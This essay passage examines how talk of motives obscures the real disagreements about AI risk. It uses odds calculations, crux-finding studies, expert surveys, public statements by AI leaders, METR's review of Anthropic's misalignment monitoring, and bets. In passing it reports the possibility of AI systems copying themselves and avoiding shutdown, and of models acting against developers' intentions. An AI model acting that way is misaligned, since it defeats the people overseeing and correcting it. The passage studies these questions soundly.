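Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises, so he has an interest in showing that the industry is behind the attacks on people who share his concerns. That is a good reason to check how he chose the accounts and what he counted as a tie, but anyone can look up the posts, so his interest is no reason to doubt that they exist.

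### Whether opposite discounts cancel

If both sides have interests, it is tempting to think that the interests cancel out and that listeners can ignore them. The odds method shows when this is right. Take the two invented speakers from earlier, one who profits from alarm and one who profits from calm. The first gives a warning with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not, and the second gives a reassurance with those probabilities swapped. If a listener hears both, and the speakers made up their minds independently, the combined likelihood ratio is

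0.95/0.8 × 0.8/0.95 = 1.

The two statements cancel exactly, so a listener who began at 10% stays at 10%. But this happens only because the speakers' incentives are equally strong and neither speaker depends on the other. The next table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

| What the listener hears | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
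| One warning and one reassurance, with equal incentives | 1.00 | 10% |
| The same, but the reassuring speaker has a weaker incentive | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| The same as the first row, but the second speaker always contradicts the first | 1.19 | 12% |
| Five independent warnings and one reassurance | 1.99 | 18% |
| Five warnings that all repeat one person's opinion, and one reassurance | 1.00 | 10% |

In the second row, the speaker with the weaker incentive would give a reassurance with probability 0.4 if the danger were real and 0.9 if it were not. This makes his reassurance stronger evidence, so the two statements no longer cancel out. In the third row, the reassurance is not evidence at all, because the second speaker would have contradicted any warning. The same is true of attacks from an account on X that attacks everyone who warns about AI.

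The last two rows differ only in where the opinions come from. Someone who only counts posts cannot tell whether five people studied the question independently or all listened to the same podcast.

When the statements cancel, each listener returns to the estimate she had before anyone spoke. Two people who started at 10% and 60% therefore still disagree about AI, and the truth need not lie halfway between the statements.

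Kelly points out that a whole can be unbiased even when its parts are very biased, and Public Discourse gives courts as an example. Each lawyer argues for one side, but the verdict may still be fair. This is because the jury hears each side's evidence and the other side's objections to it, under rules that both must follow, not because the lawyers' biases cancel out. If the lawyers only stated their conclusions and accused each other of being paid, the jury would learn almost nothing.

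In the real dispute, nobody knows the probabilities in the table. A listener may be unable to tell whether an investor's judgement is distorted more by his shares than a charity director's is by her salary, or how many people on each side are repeating one another. The listener then doesn't know whether their statements, taken together, should make her more or less worried about AI. To find out, she has to examine the reasons they give.

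## How talk of motives hides the real disagreement

Many of the reasons given on each side of the AI dispute don't matter much, even to the people who give them. The ones that matter most point to cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a party's position. Suppose an engineer opposes a pause in AI development and often says that developers can always switch a misbehaving system off. The off switch is a crux for her only if she would support the pause after seeing a system prevent its own shutdown.

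The question about the off switch is an empirical crux, because the answer depends on how AI systems behave. A value crux is about what is worth having or risking. Two people may agree that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure most cancers ten years sooner. If one would take that chance and the other would not, they have a value crux, and asking both to assume the same facts will reveal it.

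### How a motive explanation stops the search

*五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (roughly "Five men's 'AI doomsday' show"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, attributes the positions of both sides to their interests. According to the article, Dario Amodei wants Anthropic to look safe before it sells shares, and Sam Altman needs a reason to delay selling shares in OpenAI. Elon Musk is behind and would like the leaders to slow down, while Jensen Huang sells the equipment. President Trump fears losing America's lead over China, and before the midterm elections he wants voters to dismiss complaints that data centres raise electricity prices. The article concludes that the debate has nothing to do with the fate of humanity.

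All of these motives may be real, but a reader who is satisfied with them has no reason to ask whether the danger is real too. A reader told that Amodei is worried because of a cyberattack by AI agents can look up what the agents did, while a reader told that he is worried because he is about to sell shares has nothing more to look up. The article also presents a reason as if it were a motive. Trump's fear about China depends on the claim that a slowdown would let China catch up, and few people will check whether this is true once they have attributed it to his interests.

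People who explain their opponents by motives also tend to mistake a difference in values for an error. An accelerationist might believe that AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and think its benefits justify the risk. A critic who assumes that his AI shares have blinded him will send him more evidence of a danger he already acknowledges. They never discuss whether anyone has the right to take such a risk on other people's behalf. The same happens when critics call a cautious woman anxious and keep assuring her that the odds are low.

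People can also stretch a motive explanation to fit any counterexample. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares there vested, as Mills reported. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* (2026) still calls his message a "pitch" in which he is "presented as a kind of Good Samaritan". If keeping the shares would have shown greed, and giving them up is part of the pitch, nothing Coxon could have done would count against the explanation.

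Finally, suspicion about motives discourages people from conceding a point. When Amodei said on CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon, the blogger paddo read this as a way to keep control of the technology. A safety researcher who lowers her p(doom) from 30% to 10% can expect to be accused of having exaggerated for her donors, and an investor who raises his from 0% to 5% of having known all along and taken the money. Both then have good reason to concede nothing next time, which deprives their opponents of the easiest way to learn which arguments matter to them.

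### What researchers found when they looked for cruxes

An adversarial collaboration is a project in which people who disagree investigate their disagreement together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in 2024, describes one from April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. For eight weeks both groups read, made forecasts, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. The table gives each group's median answers.

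| | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
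| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely moved towards each other, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. They could summarise each other's views well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. They also agreed that very capable AI was coming, and nearly agreed about the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

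One of the strongest short-term cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Yet the institute expected one of its best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. An invented example shows why even a good question may close so little of the gap. Before a test for dangerous abilities, a worried expert puts the chance that it will find some at 40%, and a sceptic puts it at 10%.

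| | Expert's estimate of catastrophe | Sceptic's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| If the test finds dangerous abilities | 26% | 5.5% | 20.5 |
| If it finds none | 16% | 0.5% | 15.5 |

A bad result would make the sceptic more than five times as worried but would still widen the gap. If the true chance of a bad result is 25%, the test will close 12% of the gap on average. The institute adds that if people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would settle most of the disagreement, because if there were, they would already disagree less.

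The sceptics seldom found theoretical arguments persuasive, but said they would respond to real-world demonstrations. After the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it would be useful to question the same 22 people again.

Even this project attracted an explanation by motive. One reader of the results thought the concerned group might be biased, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising his estimate to 2% or 3%. Another reader instead explained the disagreement by how each group argues. People who predict a break with the past need a theory of why the future will be different, so they rely on long arguments, while people who expect continuity can point to the historical record. This explanation is more useful because it gives both groups a question to work on, which is how far history is a guide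 to something without precedent.

The participants were few, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and also funds work on AI safety, suggested some of the concerned experts. The results are therefore weak evidence of what ordinary AI researchers disagree about. They also do not rule out motives as an explanation. People protecting their reputations or friendships would be slow to change their minds, but so would honest people with very different ideas of how the world works. The institute mentions both possibilities. It also found that a highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

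Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, searched for disagreements in a much larger body of arguments, without needing anyone's cooperation. They used AI models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives. The models broke each guest's argument about AI into premises and sorted these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared optimists with pessimists, pair by pair, and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The next table covers the debate about existential risk. (Definitions make up the rest of each column.)

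| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists spent a lot of time on facts but seldom disagreed about them. About two thirds of their root disagreements were about what will happen or what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people's own AI assistants will block attacks by hostile ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks keeping a superintelligence safe forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safety measures can keep up with AI and whether people could recover from a failure.

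Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of the disagreements, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness, but he doubted that they could replace human company.

Koçak and colleagues studied what people said in interviews, which may differ from what convinced them, and they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. An investor who wants to keep building AI will find it easier to believe that the risk is small than to announce that he doesn't mind it. His motive would then appear in the data as a forecast of low risk. The method could also miss some differences in values. Nearly everyone rejects extinction, but they may still have very different Faust parameters, and an interviewer may never ask about them.

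*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, published in February 2025, found two clusters of opinion. Experts in the first see AI as a tool that people can control, while those in the second see it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The first group tended to want advanced AI sooner and to know less about safety research. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other experts.

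Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That would be good news, since it is easier to explain an argument than to change someone's interests. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may have come first. Field also gave participants short texts, chosen at random, three of which warned about the dangers of technology, and the participants' opinions hardly changed. A short extract is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that ignorance is the main problem. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

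### Coxon, Amodei, Marcus and Huang

In September 2026 Coxon, Amodei, Jensen Huang and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of exaggerated claims about AI, all gave their views within about a week. Commentators said a great deal about their motives, but the dispute itself is about at least four things: timing, control, coordination and acceptable risk.

Their disagreement about timing is smaller than it sounds. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, answers that it will not do so by 2030. But something with a 2% chance could happen, and probably won't. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers a decade. Someone who gave extinction a 1% chance by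 2030 and a 10% chance in the next six years could agree with Hubinger and come close to agreeing with Marcus. All of them should say what probability they give to each period before arguing further.

Marcus also handles Coxon's testimony well. He rejects the personal attacks, including an unsupported claim that Coxon was a Democratic operative, and says Coxon was in a position to know what people at the two companies think. He considers other parts of the warning speculative or outside Coxon's expertise.

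The most specific prediction in Amodei's September essay is about a lesser disaster. He worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. By the autumn of 2027 it should be much clearer whether he was right. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, suggests a useful way to analyse such predictions. He divides the belief that superintelligence is close into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and that those systems will quickly transform the world. Each claim is partly about direction and partly about speed, so a sceptic can accept the direction and dispute the speed without calling anyone a charlatan.

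The next question is whether developers can keep advanced AI under control. Coxon thinks the companies' safety work is inadequate under the pressure of a race, though Stanciuc points out that he did not call it fake. Huang regards safety as an engineering problem. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of research before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the chance depends on how carefully people build it.

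In his November essay, Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This criticism would be just as good if Amodei owned no shares. It also suggests asking him what evidence would convince him that nobody can build AI safely. Until he answers, outsiders cannot tell whether he ought to have stopped already.

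The disagreement about coordination is mostly about how rivals would behave. Would Chinese companies slow down if American ones did, and could inspectors tell if they cheated? Coxon wrote that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, so he wants to slow down without stopping. Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). If inspectors could reliably enforce a ban everywhere, Amodei would lose one of his main objections, though he would still regret the delay to new medicines.

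Accelerationists can give a different answer from Huang's. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who wants advanced AI soon can support limits on the pace of AI development if he thinks an accident would cause a longer delay. Rao and Huang disagree about which policy would advance AI fastest, and neither man's enthusiasm for AI can settle that.

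The last question is how much risk is acceptable and who may decide to take it. Coxon wrote that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its office messaging software. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, but his company is still building AI. Paddo concludes that the two men were never arguing about the danger, only about "who gets to hold the wheel". They do disagree about that, but they also disagree about whether a ban could work. Paddo's readers might miss this second disagreement because paddo has told them that Amodei's agreement was only a tactic.

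Huang has said that the chance of the world ending in 2030 is 0%, so he has not had to say what risk he would accept. An interviewer could ask what he would want if it were 5%. He has said that the labs should shut down if nobody can control their products, so he might be closer to Coxon on values than the insults suggest.

### When interests are the disagreement

Some disputes have no crux to find, because the parties understand each other and want different things. Scott Alexander's 2018 essay *Conflict vs. Mistake* contrasts two views of politics. Mistake theorists see it as doctors arguing about how to treat a patient, and they value debate because somebody has the wrong diagnosis. Conflict theorists see it as a war between groups with opposed interests, and they think debate matters little. Alexander leans towards mistake theory. He also points out that a conflict does not require villains,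 since decent people can have incompatible aims.

A data centre that raises electricity bills in a nearby town creates a conflict between the company and the residents, even if they agree about how much the bills will rise and how much the company will earn. If the residents ask who profits, their question is relevant. They may need a lawyer or a better deal, and another study of electricity prices would not help them.

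Karpf makes a similar argument about power. He asks whether, even if Amodei is sincere, the AI industry should be allowed to police itself when Anthropic talks of a $30 trillion market. As with ethics rules for government officials, the answer does not depend on anyone's honesty.

Conflict theory is a less convincing explanation of disputes about extinction, which would kill shareholders and their critics alike. But their interests can still differ beforehand, because an investor may collect most of the profit from a risk that everybody shares. To distinguish conflicting interests from mistaken beliefs, one could ask both sides to imagine that everyone in the world owned an equal share of the AI companies. If they would still disagree about how fast to build AI, their dispute is about more than who gets the money.

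### Outside checks and bets

A company's incentives also matter when outsiders decide whether to believe its report on the safety of its own product, because the company wants a reassuring result and outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Sending someone to inspect the company's work is more likely to settle the question than arguing about how honest its managers are.

In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR thought this was probably right, but attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also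 seen examples that the public version leaves out, and because of them it thought less of Anthropic's monitoring than it would have from the published evidence alone.

Nobody could have worked this out from a theory about the chief executive's character. A cynic would have wrongly rejected the company's conclusion, and an admirer would have wrongly accepted its argument. If the evaluator is right that the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, the models will become less safe as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

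The evaluator's agreement that the risk is low is weaker evidence if its methods could easily miss a higher risk. If the evaluator had a 90% chance of calling the risk low when it was low and a 60% chance when it was high, a reader who started at 50% should end up only 60% confident that the risk is low. Its criticism of the safeguards would be stronger evidence, provided the evaluator seldom criticises safeguards that work.

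People question evaluators' motives too. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator to work inside AI companies, so it might be gentle with Anthropic to keep its access. Karpf expects such evaluators to want jobs at those companies. The accounts that Johnston studied also attacked METR, and such critics could say that it benefits when people are alarmed about AI. A determined critic could attribute any reassuring finding to METR's wish to keep its access and any worrying one to its interest in alarm, and so learn nothing from its work.

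It would be better to have a second group repeat the work with the same access, ideally one that a government chooses and pays. Evaluators don't need to be free of motives, as long as any who skewed the results would probably get caught. Catching them is harder when part of the evidence is secret, because the public has to take the evaluators' word for what it contains.

Bets also make motives matter less, because someone who will lose money if he is wrong has a reason to be accurate, whatever else he wants. Marcus and an Anthropic researcher could bet on whether outside evaluators will find, by September 2027, that a swarm of AI agents could carry out the attack Amodei described. They would have to agree on what counts as taking over the internet and who decides, and in doing so might discover that they expect much the same thing.

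Nobody could collect on an ordinary bet that the world will end, so when the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky could earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129 by then, so he would gain on average only if the chance of the world ending was more than about 35%.

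A hundred dollars is too little to prove that either man meant what he said, since people make small bets for fun. The head of a large AI company would hardly notice losing $10,000, and might gladly lose it if his confidence impressed investors. To show sincerity, the stake has to be large compared with what the person gains when others believe him. Bets also can't settle disagreements about values, because no event will show whether a 1% risk was worth taking.

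### The costs of enmity

Attacking people's motives may itself make AI more dangerous. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an essay discussed on LessWrong, argues that when two groups are told they are enemies and believe it, they stop looking for agreements that would benefit both. They are then more likely to use their power against each other, and AI will give them a great deal of power. The main example is a public message in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The essay suggests that people consider how loudly and how often they need to say such things, even when they believe them, but it does not call for lying.

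Several readers disagreed. One replied that enmity is often one-sided. If AI companies regard governments as obstacles to get rid of, this reader argued, a government is in danger if it doesn't know that, and Yudkowsky was warning it. Another said that avoiding the subject would distort the truth. This reader thought Altman and Amodei were plainly on worse terms than ordinary competitors, and that plans that rely on their cooperation would fail if nobody was willing to say so.

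These are good reasons to speak openly about hostility when there is evidence of it, but weaker reasons to guess at it. Altman and Musk had been fighting in court that spring, and Altman and Amodei are direct rivals, yet within hours of Amodei's call to slow down, both Altman and Musk had endorsed it. Endorsing an essay is much easier than keeping an agreement, but anyone who had assumed that enmity alone would decide their responses would not have thought it worth asking them.

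The strongest disagreement came from a reader who said that people who insist on building something that will probably destroy humanity are enemies with whom no compromise is possible. Someone answered that you can try to stop people from doing a terrible thing without calling them terrible people. A researcher who hears that her work might kill everyone can ask why, and there may turn out to be a point that would change her mind. If she hears that she is evil, she will probably stop listening, and colleagues who might have talked her out of the work may decide there is no point in trying.
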